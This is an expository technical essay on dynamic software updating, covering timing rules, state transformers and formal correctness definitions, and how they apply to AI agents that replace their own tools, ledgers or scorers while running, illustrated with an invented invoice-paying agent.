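# Dynamic software updating as a model for safe self-modification by AI agents

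## Changing a program while it runs, and agents that replace their own parts

Dynamic software updating (DSU) is the practice of replacing the code and data of a running program without stopping it or discarding its state. Most software never needs it, because the operator can shut the program down, install the new version and restart it, and users put up with the gap. Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, wrote that this delay is sometimes unacceptable, and Hicks, Moore and Nettles, in *Dynamic Software Updating*, gave telephone switches, financial transaction processors, airline reservations and air traffic control as examples. A common remedy is to buy spare machines that take over during the change. Around 2000, Visa ran its 50-million-line transaction system on 21 mainframes, changed it up to 20,000 times a year and tolerated less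 than 0.5% downtime. But spare hardware is expensive, and the standby machine still has to get whatever the first machine held in memory.

A restart also discards what the program holds in memory. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, list caches, open connections and partial computations among the losses, and say that rebuilding them takes seconds to minutes. Sometimes they cannot be recovered at all. Hayden, Magill and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, describe a file server whose new release limits the number of connections from any one host. An update that closed every open connection would leave the server in a valid state for the new version, but an operator willing to do that could simply restart it. Live updating is meant to let clients continue what they were doing.

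AI agents have begun to raise the same problem. An agent here is a language model plus the ordinary software around it, called the harness, which builds the model's inputs, runs its tools and keeps its records. Shi and colleagues expect future harnesses to write and install changes to their own components while still serving requests. If each change requires a restart, the agent repeatedly drops its current tasks, and the lost time adds up when changes are frequent. Worse, a faulty change can disable the process that would have repaired it.

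Restarting a program to change one part also interrupts the parts that haven't changed. Shi and colleagues give the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor that runs all its extensions in one shared process and cannot unload the code of a single extension. Of the 100 most-installed extensions, 87 contain executable code, so removing any one of those 87 means restarting the process for every extension.

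### A running program as state and code

For most purposes a running program is a pair $(s, c)$. The code $c$ is the set of instructions, and the state $s$ is everything the program has built up since it started, including how far it has got. A live update replaces the code with a new version $c'$ and passes the state through a function $T$, the state transformer, which converts the old version's data into the form the new version expects:

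$$(s, c) \longrightarrow (T(s), c')$$

A restart would instead give $(s_0, c')$, where $s_0$ is the blank state in which the new version begins.

Hicks and colleagues define a patch this way, as new code with an optional state transformer, and give a small example. A function `f` adds two numbers and increments `num`, which counts the calls to `f`. The new version multiplies the numbers instead. The transformer's single line copies the old value of `num` into the new version's `num`, so that the count survives.

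The pair leaves out the computation in progress when an update arrives. Hayden, Magill and colleagues include it in a three-part description, $\langle p; \sigma; e \rangle$: the program text $p$, the stored data $\sigma$, and the expression $e$ that the machine is currently evaluating. During an update, the new program text replaces $p$ and the transformer runs at once on $\sigma$, but the rest of $e$ stays the same. A function that had already started therefore finishes under its old instructions, and only later calls use the new ones. For a while after the update, old and new code both run on the same data, which causes many of the difficulties of live updating.

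### Fit, timing and conversion

A new version can work correctly from a fresh start and still fail when someone installs it in a running program. The update's designer has to ensure that the parts still fit together, that the update happens at a safe moment, and that the transformer converts the old state properly.

Problems of fit are the easiest to see. In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues describe a small web server in which one function, `parse`, calls another, `escape`. The new version of `escape` takes two arguments instead of one, and the programmer has changed `parse` to match. If the update takes effect just as `parse` begins, the old `parse` keeps running and calls the new `escape` with one argument too few. An interface check catches this sort of mistake by testing whether a new component accepts and returns the kinds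 of values that the components around it use. Hicks and colleagues also allow a patch to include a stub, a small adapter that translates calls from old callers to the new function.

Timing is harder, because a badly timed update can pass every interface check. Suppose the patch to `f` arrives just as a call to the old `f` is starting. The transformer copies `num`, and then the old call increments the old `num`, which the new version will never read. The count is now one too low, but there is no type error or crash to reveal the mistake.

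In *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update*, An, Ma and colleagues describe a client that obtains a token from an authorisation component and sends it to a server, which asks the same component to verify it. The new version of the component uses stronger encryption and cannot read tokens issued by the old version. Each version has only one internal state, so there is only one way to map the old state to the new, and that mapping looks harmless. But the system deadlocks if the update happens after the client has obtained its token and before the server has verified it. The information that makes this moment unsafe is in the token, which is held outside the component. Researchers have proposed several timing rules to avoid updating at such moments, such as forbidding changes to a function while it is executing.

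The remaining task is converting the old program's data for the new one. In another example from Hayden, Smith and colleagues, the old program stores entries with a key and a value, and the new one adds a priority. The transformer copies the key and value across, but it must also fill in the priority field. Hicks and colleagues built a tool that writes much of this code automatically by comparing the two versions, and it gives each new field a default value. Where the tool cannot find a translation, it leaves a blank for the programmer to fill in. A default always has the right type, but whether it is the right value depends on what the field means, and the source code may not contain that information.

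The questions also interact. Hayden, Magill and colleagues point out that a developer has to reason about the old version, the new version and the transformer together, and repeat this for every update point (a moment in the program's execution when the change may take effect).

### What an agent is made of

It helps to know which parts of an agent act as code and which as state before asking these questions of it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's reusable configuration as a triple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{H}, \theta)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), $\mathcal{H}$ is its architecture (the harness, the workflow and any division of labour among several agents), and $\theta$ is the model's parameters (weights). The triple covers what an agent keeps from one task to the next, so it leaves out work in progress.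 The table below adds work in progress because it matters a great deal for a live update.

| Part | What it contains | Ordinary or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine the model's output | Learned |
| Harness | The control loop, permissions, session records, scheduling of sub-agents | Ordinary code |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as a search, a shell or a ledger | Usually ordinary code; some contain a trained model |
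| Prompts | Standing instructions in natural language | Text, whose effect depends on the weights |
| Memory | Notes and records from earlier work | Data, whose effect depends on the weights |
| Work in progress | The conversation so far, unfinished tool calls, half-written files, and the KV cache (stored intermediate results for text the model has already read) | State |

Prompts and memory do not clearly belong to either side of the pair. The harness treats a stored note such as "check totals twice for this supplier" as data and copies it like any other record, but once the model reads the note, it works as an instruction. Zhou and colleagues write the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action $a$ given the available information $x$, as $\pi_\theta(a \mid x; \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{H})$. A change to a prompt or a tool can therefore alter the policy while every weight stays the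 same, and new weights can change the effect of an unchanged prompt.

At present, agents mostly change the parts that are easiest to inspect. Of the 108 research methods that Zhou and colleagues catalogued, 51 update assets, 43 update architecture and 14 update model parameters. The pattern is stronger among the 14 coding products in the same survey. Thirteen document lasting changes to assets and three to architecture, but none documents lasting updates to its own deployed weights from the repositories it works on. The survey attributes this partly to the difficulty of undoing mistakes in weights. A user can delete one bad memory, but restoring an earlier set of weights discards every change included in the later one. Learned parts still get replaced, since a provider may release a new model or a replaced tool may contain a trained classifier.

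### Change between runs and change during a run

The best-known self-modifying agents avoid most of the live-update problem by changing only between runs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which coding agents rewrite their own Python code around a fixed language model. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving the change beneficial, but it uses testing instead of proof. The system keeps an archive of agents and in each round picks one as a parent, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent studies logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then runs this child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. Over 80 rounds, with models from 2024 and early 2025, the best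 agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

In that system, a fixed procedure written by people sets what kind of improvement the parent looks for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow. The language model, the evaluator and the task data stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. On a test of predicting whether conferences accepted research papers, accuracy rose from 0.0 to a median of 0.710. The first agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the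 required format, so part of the early gain was a repair of fit, in the sense used above.

In both systems a child is a new program that starts each test task from the beginning. No call is in progress when the code changes, so the update doesn't need to be timed, and the evaluation exposes many incompatibilities before anyone relies on the child. Converting old data is mostly unnecessary too, but some hyperagents invented a performance tracker that writes scores to a file and a memory of insights that later generations consult. A descendant that changed the format of those records would have to convert the old ones or lose them, just as a server would.

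Other agents change in the middle of a task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which modifies itself by monkey patching (overwriting parts of a program in memory as it runs). It also covers Live-SWE-agent, which develops its own scaffolding, particularly its tools, while fixing a software issue. Zhou and colleagues report that runtime tool-making raised Live-SWE-agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, from 70.6% to 75.4%. This is evidence that changing mid-task can improve performance. It is weaker evidence on whether live replacement is safe, because a new tool has no existing callers or old data. Replacing a tool that the agent is already using raises all three questions again.

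An agent that changes itself early also has less evidence to go on. Zhou and colleagues note that during a task the agent has only incomplete feedback, all from the current attempt, and they recommend keeping changes made at that stage narrow and reversible. Their requirements for what they call hot-swappable agents are close to those of DSU: running tasks stay tied to compatible versions of each component, the system migrates or discards state when an interface changes, and a rollback removes a component's effects along with its code.

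### An agent halfway through its invoices

In an invented example used throughout the rest of this discussion, a company that keeps its books in euros gives an agent 200 supplier invoices to enter and pay. After entering 120 of them, the agent replaces two of its own parts but keeps the same underlying language model.

The first replacement, (a), is the ledger, an ordinary piece of code. Its old records hold a supplier, an amount and a due date, and the new version adds a currency. A payment tool written for the old ledger may still send three values where the new one expects four, which is a problem of fit. If the swap happens after the agent has recorded invoice 121 but before it has marked it as paid, the invoice could be left half in one version and half in the other. The transformer also has to add a currency to the 120 existing records. It could write "EUR" in all of them, and each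 record would be well formed, but if nine of those invoices were in pounds, nine records would be wrong. The old ledger stored each amount only as a number, so the correct currency can't be recovered from the ledger's state. A more careful transformer would read it from the original invoices, where it is still printed.

The second replacement, (b), is an urgency scorer, a small trained model that reads an invoice and returns a number from 0 to 1. The harness immediately pays any invoice that scores above 0.8 and queues the rest, most urgent first. The new scorer has the same input and output format, so every interface check passes. But it may spread its scores differently. An invoice that the old scorer rated 0.85 might get 0.6 from the new one, even if both put the invoices in a sensible order. After the swap, the queue contains scores from both models, and the harness sorts them as if they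 were on the same scale. The agent could rescore the waiting invoices to make the queue consistent, but that would not show that the new scores are right or that 0.8 is still a sensible threshold, because the scorer was produced by training and nobody wrote down what score each invoice should get.

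## Formal rules for when running code may be replaced

Gupta, Jalote and Barua proved in a 1996 paper that no algorithm can decide, for every update and every moment, whether a program will behave correctly if the update takes effect then. Researchers therefore use simpler rules that a machine or a programmer can check. All of these rules forbid updates at some moments when they would be harmless, and some also permit updates at moments when they would cause harm.

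### Changed functions and changed types

A running program keeps a call stack, the list of functions that have started but not finished. Activeness safety is the rule that an update may take effect only when none of the functions it changes is on the stack. Hayden and colleagues call it probably the most popular approach, and Ksplice, a commercial system for patching the Linux kernel, uses it. The check needs only the stack and the names of the changed functions.

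The rule prevents type errors because any change to a function's arguments forces the programmer to change its callers too. In the web server described earlier, when `escape` gains a second argument, `parse` has to change as well because it calls `escape`. So if no changed function is running, no caller that still uses the old arguments is running either.

Activeness safety can delay an update, sometimes forever. A server's main function usually contains a loop that never exits, so the function never leaves the stack. Hayden and colleagues found that activeness safety would have blocked every update to all three servers they studied until they restructured the code. Part of the fix was to move the loop's body into its own function, which returns after each pass. A developer has to do this before the program starts.

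*Mutatis Mutandis* (Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues, 2007) gives a looser rule called con-freeness. It allows a function to change while it is running, provided that the remaining old instructions do not depend on the old form of any type the update changes. Code depends on a value's form when it reads one of its fields, follows a reference or calls a function, but not when it only passes the value along.

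Stoyle and colleagues state the rule in Proteus, a small formal language for programs that change while they run. For each named type $t$, the compiler inserts a marker $\mathrm{con}_t$ wherever the code depends on the form of $t$. A running program is a triple $(\Gamma, H, e)$, where $\Gamma$ lists the definition of each type, $H$ holds the functions and stored data, and $e$ is the remaining computation. An update is con-free at a given moment if, for every type $t$ it changes, $\mathrm{con}_t$ appears neither in $e$ nor in any part of $H$ that the update leaves in place.

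Their example is an operating system kernel that passes network requests to handlers. The new version gives each handler a fourth argument, a security cookie. If the update arrives when the old `dispatch` function is about to call a handler with three arguments, the state transformer would swap in a four-argument handler and the call would go wrong. The check rejects the update at that point because the marker for the handler type is still in $e$. Once `dispatch` has made the call, the marker is gone and the handler type can change, even though `dispatch` is still running and the update changes it too. Activeness safety would instead make the update wait for `dispatch` to return.

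The type-safety guarantee has two parts. First, if an update is con-free and its new code has the right types, it turns a well-typed running program into another well-typed program. Second, a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step and remain well-typed. Together, these mean that no accepted update can cause a type error, though the proof covers only programs with a single thread (one line of execution).

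Proteus also requires that only one representation of a type be in use at a time. Stoyle and colleagues considered two ways of relaxing this rule. The system could keep an old copy of the data for old code and a new copy for new code, but then two parts of the program could make different changes to what should be the same record. Or it could convert values back whenever old code needs them, but this loses information because most changes to a type add something. For example, if an update adds a currency field to a three-field ledger record, converting the record to the old form and back loses the currency.

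When a con-freeness check fails, the operator cannot tell whether to retry later or give up, because some programs never reach a point where a given type can change. Stoyle and colleagues therefore wrote an analysis that reads the source code in advance and labels each update point with the types that must not change there. A point with an empty label accepts any well-formed update. The top of a server's main loop is the most likely place for such a point, because the previous request has finished and no function is waiting to resume.

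Con-freeness restricts only changes to types, and most software changes don't alter types. Across 27 releases of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, Stoyle and colleagues counted 2,673 changed function bodies and 195 changed function types. Con-freeness permits a patch at any moment if it changes what a function does without changing any types.

### A request counted twice

The web server from Hayden and colleagues contains a change of this kind. In the old version, `parse` adds one to a counter, `cnt`, and `get_file` later writes the counter to a log. The new version moves the addition into `get_file`, just before the log entry. Either version logs a file request correctly when started afresh.

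Suppose the counter stands at 40 when a request for a file arrives. The old `parse` raises it to 41 and returns to `main`, and the update takes effect at that point. This satisfies activeness safety, because `main` is the only function on the stack and the patch doesn't change it. It also satisfies con-freeness, because nothing left to run depends on a type that has changed, and `cnt` is still an integer. Then `main` calls the new `get_file`, which raises the counter to 42 and logs 42. The server has counted one request twice, and every later count will be one too high.

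| When the update takes effect | Activeness safety | Con-freeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As `parse` begins | Forbids | Forbids | Type error |
| Inside `parse`, after `escape` returns | Forbids | Permits | Counted twice |
| After `parse` returns to `main` | Permits | Permits | Counted twice |
| At the top of the loop, before the next request | Permits | Permits | Correct |

If updates happen only at the top of the loop, a single version handles each request from start to finish. Hayden and colleagues recommend that programmers mark such points by hand, which requires knowing where one request ends and the next begins. In their tests, manual marking prevented every failure, while neither automatic rule did. The extra delay was usually under a millisecond, though a large download could prolong it.

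### Several threads at once

Many servers run several threads that share memory, which makes the top of the loop harder to reach because all the threads must be at approved points at the same time. Neamtiu and Hicks (2009) point out in *Safe and Timely Dynamic Updates for Multi-threaded Programs* that halting each thread as it arrives can cause a deadlock, because a halted thread may hold a lock that another thread needs to reach its own stopping point.

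Researchers have looked for extra moments when an update would have the same result as one at a point the programmer approved. In their example, each thread repeatedly fetches an event, processes it and cleans up, and the programmer has approved updates only at the top of this loop. If an update arrives just after the fetch and changes only the fetching function, the rest of the pass is the same in both versions, so the program behaves as if the update had come at the end of the pass. If the update changes only processing and clean-up, the program behaves as if it had come at the start. An update that changes both fetching and processing has to wait, because it would mix the two versions within one pass.

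A thread can register that it has entered a period when its code may be replaced and keep working, so it doesn't have to stop for the update. Neamtiu and Hicks used such techniques to apply thirteen updates to three servers, typically in under ten milliseconds. Without them, some of the updates took seconds and others never took effect.

Later work has continued to reduce the disruption caused by halting threads. *The Case for DBMS Live Patching* (2024) describes databases in which threads stop in an order set by their roles, such as listener or worker, and reports no deadlocks. In *From Global to Local Quiescence*, Rommel, Dietrich and colleagues propose patching a process without halting all its threads at the same time.

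### Quiescence, tranquility and version consistency

The rules for systems of separate components, perhaps on different machines, refer to transactions because no single stack shows everything in progress. A transaction here is a sequence of actions that carries out one task and ends in bounded time. It may start further transactions on other components.

Kramer and Magee gave the classic rule in *The evolving philosophers problem* (1990), which is that a component may be replaced when it is quiescent. To prepare for a change, a manager tells certain components to become passive. A passive component finishes the transactions it has started and starts no new ones, but it keeps serving requests from other components so that they can finish theirs. A component is quiescent when it is passive, it is not taking part in any transaction, and no other component will start a transaction that needs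 it. The last condition requires every component that can call it, directly or through intermediaries, to be passive too.

Quiescence can require many components to become passive. Wermelinger (1997), in *A Hierarchic Architecture Model for Dynamic Reconfiguration*, describes two clients that each reach a server through an agent (here an intermediary program) and a shared manager. Replacing the server requires all six components to become passive. Wermelinger objects that the clients could have kept running while the manager held their requests until the new server was ready. An advantage of quiescence is that it needs only a fixed map of which components may call which and which transactions set off others. The system reaches quiescence in finite time as long as every transaction ends and its initiator is notified.

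Vandewoude and colleagues proposed tranquility to reduce the waiting. Under this rule, a component can change while a transaction is running if the component is idle and the transaction has either finished with it or not used it yet. The rule covers a transaction and the ones it starts directly, but not any that those start in turn.

The authorisation component from the previous section, whose new version cannot read old tokens, shows how tranquility can permit an unsafe update. In the version of the example in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, by Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, the client is a web portal and the server is a processing component that the portal calls. Once the portal has its token, it has finished with the authorisation component, but the processing component has not yet called that component to verify the token. Tranquility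 therefore permits an update at this point, and the verification fails. Vandewoude and colleagues had assumed that such indirect transactions are independent of the top-level transaction. Where that is true, tranquility is the less disruptive rule, but Baresi and colleagues say that engineers can find it hard to tell whether it is true.

Their own rule, version consistency, follows a request all the way down. Let $\mathrm{ext}(T)$ be the transaction $T$ together with every transaction it sets off, directly or indirectly, and let $h_X$ be the component that runs transaction $X$. When $c'$ replaces $c$, the transaction $T$ is version consistent if

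$$\nexists\, T_1, T_2 \in \mathrm{ext}(T) \;\text{ such that }\; h_{T_1} = c \;\text{ and }\; h_{T_2} = c'.$$

No request uses both the old and the new version. The authorisation component can be replaced before the portal requests its token or after the token is verified, but not in between. Quiescence would delay the replacement until the portal and the processing component had both finished their transactions, and would prevent them from starting new ones.

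To check the rule, each component tracks whether each request has already used it and whether the request may use it again. The component can be replaced when it is idle and no request has both used it and might return. Wrongly assuming that a request may return only delays the update, but wrongly assuming that it won't is unsafe. Baresi and colleagues built a tool that analyzes compiled code to determine whether a request may return, by finding which calls the program can still reach. Without that information, the method waits about as long as quiescence does.

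Under heavy traffic, a component may never reach a point where it can be replaced unless the system intervenes. In tests on a travel-booking system of 14 components, waiting for such a point failed to update one busy component within 30 seconds when requests came less than half a second apart. The system can instead hold back new requests for the component, which delayed some of them by up to two seconds, compared with three under quiescence. Keeping both versions running until the old one had finished its work added a delay of less than half a second.

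### What counts as a transaction for an agent

All these rules concern ordinary software, so applying them to the invented invoice agent is analysis, not an experimental finding. Activeness safety is very easy to satisfy, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to produce text, and during those waits no ledger function is on the harness's stack. The rule would therefore allow the new ledger to be installed after invoice 121 is recorded but before it is marked as paid. Con-freeness is more useful here because it blocks the new ledger until the update also includes a payment tool that sends four values and any running copy of the old payment tool has finished using the ledger. It places no restriction on updating the urgency scorer, whose types stay the same.

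The rules for components depend on how much work counts as a transaction. If a transaction is a single tool call, the component reaches quiescence within seconds, but invoice 121 can still be split between two ledgers. If a transaction is the whole plan for one invoice (read it, score it, record it, pay it, mark it as paid), the harness waits until invoice 121 is finished before making the change, which works well for the ledger.

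The rule from Baresi and colleagues doesn't suit the scorer, because the payment queue ranks invoices against each other by score. Even if each invoice got all its scores from one model, the queue would still be out of order if different models scored different invoices. Baresi and colleagues assume that separate transactions don't interfere with each other, but invoices do interfere when they compete for a place in a shared queue. To fix this, the harness could treat the whole queue as one transaction, or rescore everything in it when the model is swapped.

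Treating the entire task as the transaction avoids the mixture, but it delays both replacements until the agent has dealt with all 200 invoices, and they may never happen. If invoice 131 is in pounds and the agent won't enter it without a currency, the agent can't finish the task until the harness installs the new ledger, which the harness can't do until the task ends. The same deadlock occurs if the agent requests the swap through a tool call and waits for the result, because the call is part of the task. The harness would have to record the request and act on it later, for instance at a pause the agent asks for.

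The time an agent takes to reach quiescence is also less certain than it is for a server. Kramer and Magee's rule relies on every transaction ending in bounded time. The harness can put a time limit on a tool call, but a model can keep adding steps to a plan, and a payment that needs a manager's approval may stay open all weekend. A limit on steps or hours would restore the bound, but it would sometimes interrupt work that was going well, and an interrupted payment needs a way to stop without being left half-finished.

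Tranquility would be a poor choice if the tools call each other. Suppose the payment tool calls the scorer for a fresh score before it releases any money. The harness gets 0.85 from the old scorer and sends the invoice for payment. The harness has now finished with the scorer and the payment tool has not yet called it, as with the portal and its token, so tranquility allows a swap. The new scorer then returns 0.6, and the payment tool rejects an invoice that the harness has already removed from the queue.

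Version consistency would catch this, but enforcing it requires knowing which components a request may still use. An ordinary program's code limits the possibilities, whereas an agent's model picks each tool as it goes along, so an analysis of the harness can conclude only that any available tool might come next. Every tool the agent has used would then have to stay unchanged until the transaction ended, which is little better than quiescence. The harness could narrow the possibilities by making the agent declare the tools for each plan in advance and blocking any others. An undeclared call would then fail visibly instead of reaching the wrong version.

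Running two versions side by side would work better for the scorer than for the ledger. The old scorer could finish the invoices it had started while the new one took the rest, as long as the queue kept their scores apart. Two ledgers would have to write to the same records in different formats, which Proteus rules out.

### Old plans in the context

While working on the first 120 invoices, the model may have written a plan to record the supplier, amount and due date of each remaining invoice, then pay the urgent ones. The plan is still in its context (the text the model reads before each response) after the harness installs the new ledger. Like an old function on the stack, the plan began before the update, depends on the old three-field record, and will guide what happens afterwards. But the harness stores it as ordinary text, so neither a search of the stack nor a check for $\mathrm{con}_t$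 will find the dependence.

If the model follows the plan and sends three values, an interface check will reject the call, and the model can read the new tool description and try again. The check won't catch other dependences. For example, the model may plan to leave invoices 140 and 155 until last because the old scorer rated them below 0.3. That plan has no type to check, and the new scorer might put both invoices near the top.

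The context may also hold copies of old records. Suppose invoice 57 was in pounds and the transformer correctly added "GBP" to its ledger entry. Later the model corrects a misspelt supplier name and writes the record back from the three-field copy in its context. If the harness accepts the old format and fills in "EUR" by default, the write replaces "GBP" with "EUR". Stoyle and colleagues warned that information can be lost in this way when values pass back and forth between two forms.

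For version consistency, reading a tool's description or output should probably count as using that version of the tool, even if the agent never calls it afterward. The use would last as long as the text, or anything the model derived from it, stayed in the context.

The comparison with a stack has limits. An old function must carry out its remaining instructions, while a model that reads a notice of the change may or may not revise its plan. A function also leaves the stack when it returns, but a plan remains in the context after the agent has completed it. The harness could delete the plan at the moment of the swap and have the model write a new one from the current tool descriptions. It would also have to find any traces of the old plan, such as a summary of the conversation or a saved note that a ledger record has three fields.

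## Formal definitions of a correct update and a correct state transfer

The web server double-counted even though its update obeyed two timing rules, so the definition of a correct update must cover more than timing. One candidate requires the updated program to do exactly what the old one would have done. Hayden and colleagues trace this view to Kramer and Magee, and cite Bloom and Day's objection that it forbids bug fixes and new features.

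### Reaching a state of the new version

Gupta and colleagues compare the updated program with the new version instead. Let $\mathrm{Reach}(c')$ be the set of states that the new code $c'$ can get into when it begins from its own blank state $s_0$ and receives some sequence of inputs. An update in state $s$ is valid if the program eventually enters that set:

$$(T(s), c') \longrightarrow^{*} (s'', c') \quad\text{with}\quad s'' \in \mathrm{Reach}(c').$$

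Under the definition usually called reachability, an update is correct if the program eventually enters a state that a freshly started copy of the new version could reach. The program may pass through other states first, for instance while an old function finishes. After it enters a reachable state, it does only what the fresh copy might have done.

Cazzola and Jalili, in *Dodging Unsafe Update Points in Java Dynamic Software Updating Systems*, give an example of an update that reachability correctly rules out. A Java program calls `initialize` and then `readFile`. In the old version `readFile` creates the file object, and in the new version `initialize` does. If the update arrives between the two calls, the new `readFile` tries to use an object that doesn't exist, and the program crashes. The new version, run from the start, always creates the object first, so it could never reach this state,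 and the update is invalid.

No algorithm can decide validity for every update. This follows from the halting problem, since Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program $Q$, whether $Q$ eventually stops. Given any $Q$, we can build a new version around it that starts by setting a flag to 0 and then tests the flag. If the flag is 1, the new version runs $Q$, erases $Q$'s working data and sets the flag back to 0. Either way, it then idles forever. A fresh copy never runs $Q$, because the flag is always 0 at the test.

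Suppose the state transformer puts the running program at the test with the flag set to 1. The program then starts running $Q$, in states that a fresh copy cannot reach. The update is valid if $Q$ stops, because the program then cleans up and idles as a fresh copy would, and invalid if $Q$ never stops. A general procedure for deciding validity would therefore solve the halting problem. It is still possible to prove that a particular update is valid, and Gupta and colleagues went on to develop sufficient conditions for validity for programs in a procedural language.

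Reachability can also misclassify updates, and Hayden and colleagues observe that the definition is both too strict and too loose. In the earlier file server example, the new release limits connections from any one host. If the limit is five, a host might have eight connections open when the update arrives. The operator wants to keep all eight, but a fresh copy of the new version would have refused three of them. If the clients never disconnect, the server never enters a state that the new version could have reached, so the update is invalid under the definition, while an update that drops every connection is valid immediately.

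Reachability also accepts the double count. A new server that had handled 42 requests would hold 42 in its counter, so that state is reachable whether or not 42 requests actually arrived.

### What a module's clients may observe

Bloom (1983), in *Dynamic Module Replacement in a Distributed Programming System*, had already proposed a definition that takes the past into account. Bloom distinguishes a module, the continuing service that clients use, from an instance, the code and state behind it at a given time. Clients rely on the specification they knew when they began using the module, and a replacement must not violate it.

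Bloom's example is a generator of unique identifiers. Its specification requires that no identifier repeat within the first $X$ requests. After $N$ requests, someone installs a faster version. The original specification is too weak for the new instance because it would allow a freshly started generator to issue any of the $N$ identifiers that its predecessor issued, and the new instance must avoid those. It is also too strong, because the new instance needs to supply only $X - N$ more identifiers without repetition.

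Two correct generators may be unable to replace each other. Suppose the running one counts up from 1 and the new one counts down. If the new one starts at least $X$ above the last identifier issued, it will not reach the old range for $X$ requests. But if the running generator had replaced an earlier one, the earlier one might have issued larger numbers, and then no starting point is known to be safe. To address this, Bloom proposes recording past replacements and the states in which each instance started and ended.

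To state the condition formally, let $F_A(h)$ be the set of future sequences of requests and replies that specification $A$ permits after a history $h$. The program's current state may fit several histories, so let $H$ be the set of all of them. The only futures that are certainly permitted are those that every history in $H$ allows:

$$P = \bigcap_{h \in H} F_A(h).$$

A specification $B$ can take over from $A$ if some starting history $k$ satisfies

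$$F_B(k) \subseteq P \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{in}(F_B(k)) = \mathrm{in}(P),$$

where $\mathrm{in}$ keeps only the requests in each sequence. The first part means that the new module never does anything its clients could have ruled out. Without the second, a module that refused every request would qualify. The new code must also implement $B$ correctly and start in a state that corresponds to $k$.

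Lost information matters because $P$ is an intersection. When the state records less about the past, it is consistent with more histories, so fewer futures remain in $P$.

New features are harder to judge. Bloom considers adding a `delete_user` operation to a mail system. Under the old specification, users existed forever once created, so a client program needed to check only once that a user existed. The first deletion breaks that program, even though it never uses the new operation. Adding an operation that only reads data is usually safer, but a `list_mail` operation could still harm a client who relied on nobody learning who had written to whom. Whether such an addition is safe depends on what the specification allowed clients to assume, and Bloom left that judgement to the programmer.

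### Specifications written as client programs

Hayden and colleagues doubt that one definition can suit every update. They ask the programmer to specify what a client should see, in a form like a test with some details left open. For a store that keeps values under names called keys, such a client-oriented specification might require that after a client stores a value under a key and performs any number of other operations that don't overwrite it, looking up the key returns the original value. This must hold for any key and value, and for an update at any permitted point in the sequence.

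That example is backward-compatible, meaning that it should hold for the old version, the new version and an update between them. Other specifications apply only after the update, such as the requirement that a newly added delete operation removes a key. A third group covers interface changes. For example, if the new version divides its keys into namespaces, every entry from before the update should be in the default namespace. Programmers can derive all three kinds mechanically from specifications for a single version. The connection limit on the file server fits none of these groups, so the programmer has to state directly which connections should survive.

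Ordinary verification tools examine one program at a time, so Hayden and colleagues merge the old and new versions into one. They rename each new function $g$ to $g'$. Wherever old code called $g$, it now calls a switch that runs $g$ before the update and $g'$ afterwards. At each update point, the merged program arbitrarily either continues or updates. If it updates, it runs the state transformer and flips the switch. They proved that the merged program can violate an assertion exactly when the updating program can. The proof covers single-threaded programs. The specification replaces the server's main loop and network code, so verification would miss mistakes in those parts.

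They tried the method with Otter, which explores a program's possible paths using symbols in place of concrete inputs, and Thor, which attempts a full proof. They tested updates to two small programs and each update between consecutive releases of Redis from 1.3.6 to 1.3.12. Redis is a widely used key-value server of about 12,000 lines.

Thor found an accidental bug in an update that changed a collection that allowed duplicates into one that didn't. The transformer could follow a null pointer (a reference to nothing) while freeing the duplicates. For Redis, the researchers deliberately omitted transformer code or put simple mistakes in it, and Otter found the fault every time.

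Checking a merged program took about four times as long as checking a single version. The worst slowdown was 6.4 times with Otter and 8.3 times with Thor. Most Otter checks finished within a minute, and the slowest for Redis took just under five. The extra time is spent considering an update at every update point the specification passes through (3.7 on average) and running the transformer each time.

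The Redis results are not proofs. Redis was too large for Thor, and to keep Otter's analysis manageable the researchers reduced "any number of other operations" to a single operation from a chosen list. Thor also failed to verify some demanding properties of the small programs. For example, it could show that the transformer for removing duplicates kept every element, but not that it left only one copy of each.

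### Old users and a changing environment

Bazzi, Makris and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic software updates*, proposed ways to automate the mapping from old state to new. Many programs have no written specification, and Shen and Bazzi (2015), in *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates*, asked what correctness can mean when "the program is its own specification". They consider updates in which the program's users and surrounding systems stay the same. An updated run then begins under the old version and ends under the new one, and nothing can change the input and output that came before the update.

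They call such a run backward compatible if it meets three conditions. The old program must not have gone wrong before the update arrived. The input and output of the whole run must satisfy the old program's specification. Every input, output and external state (such as a stored file) of the old version must still exist in the new one.

Bug fixes are a problem for this approach, because if the old behaviour is the specification, the bug is part of it. Shen and Bazzi allow some fixes, such as making a program answer where it used to crash, or stop where it used to give a wrong answer. They must also assume that the old program had not yet gone wrong, and acknowledge that no method can determine this in general.

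In a manual review of releases of an FTP server, a remote-login server and an audio-streaming server, an average of 32% of the changed functions contained at least one change of a recognisably compatible kind, such as a reworded prompt. The share of fully compatible functions could be lower, since a function may also contain other changes. The compatibility of each kind of change also depends on an assumption. For example, a reworded prompt is harmless to a human reader but could break a program that expects the old wording. Most of the unclassified changes were bug fixes specific to the program's logic.

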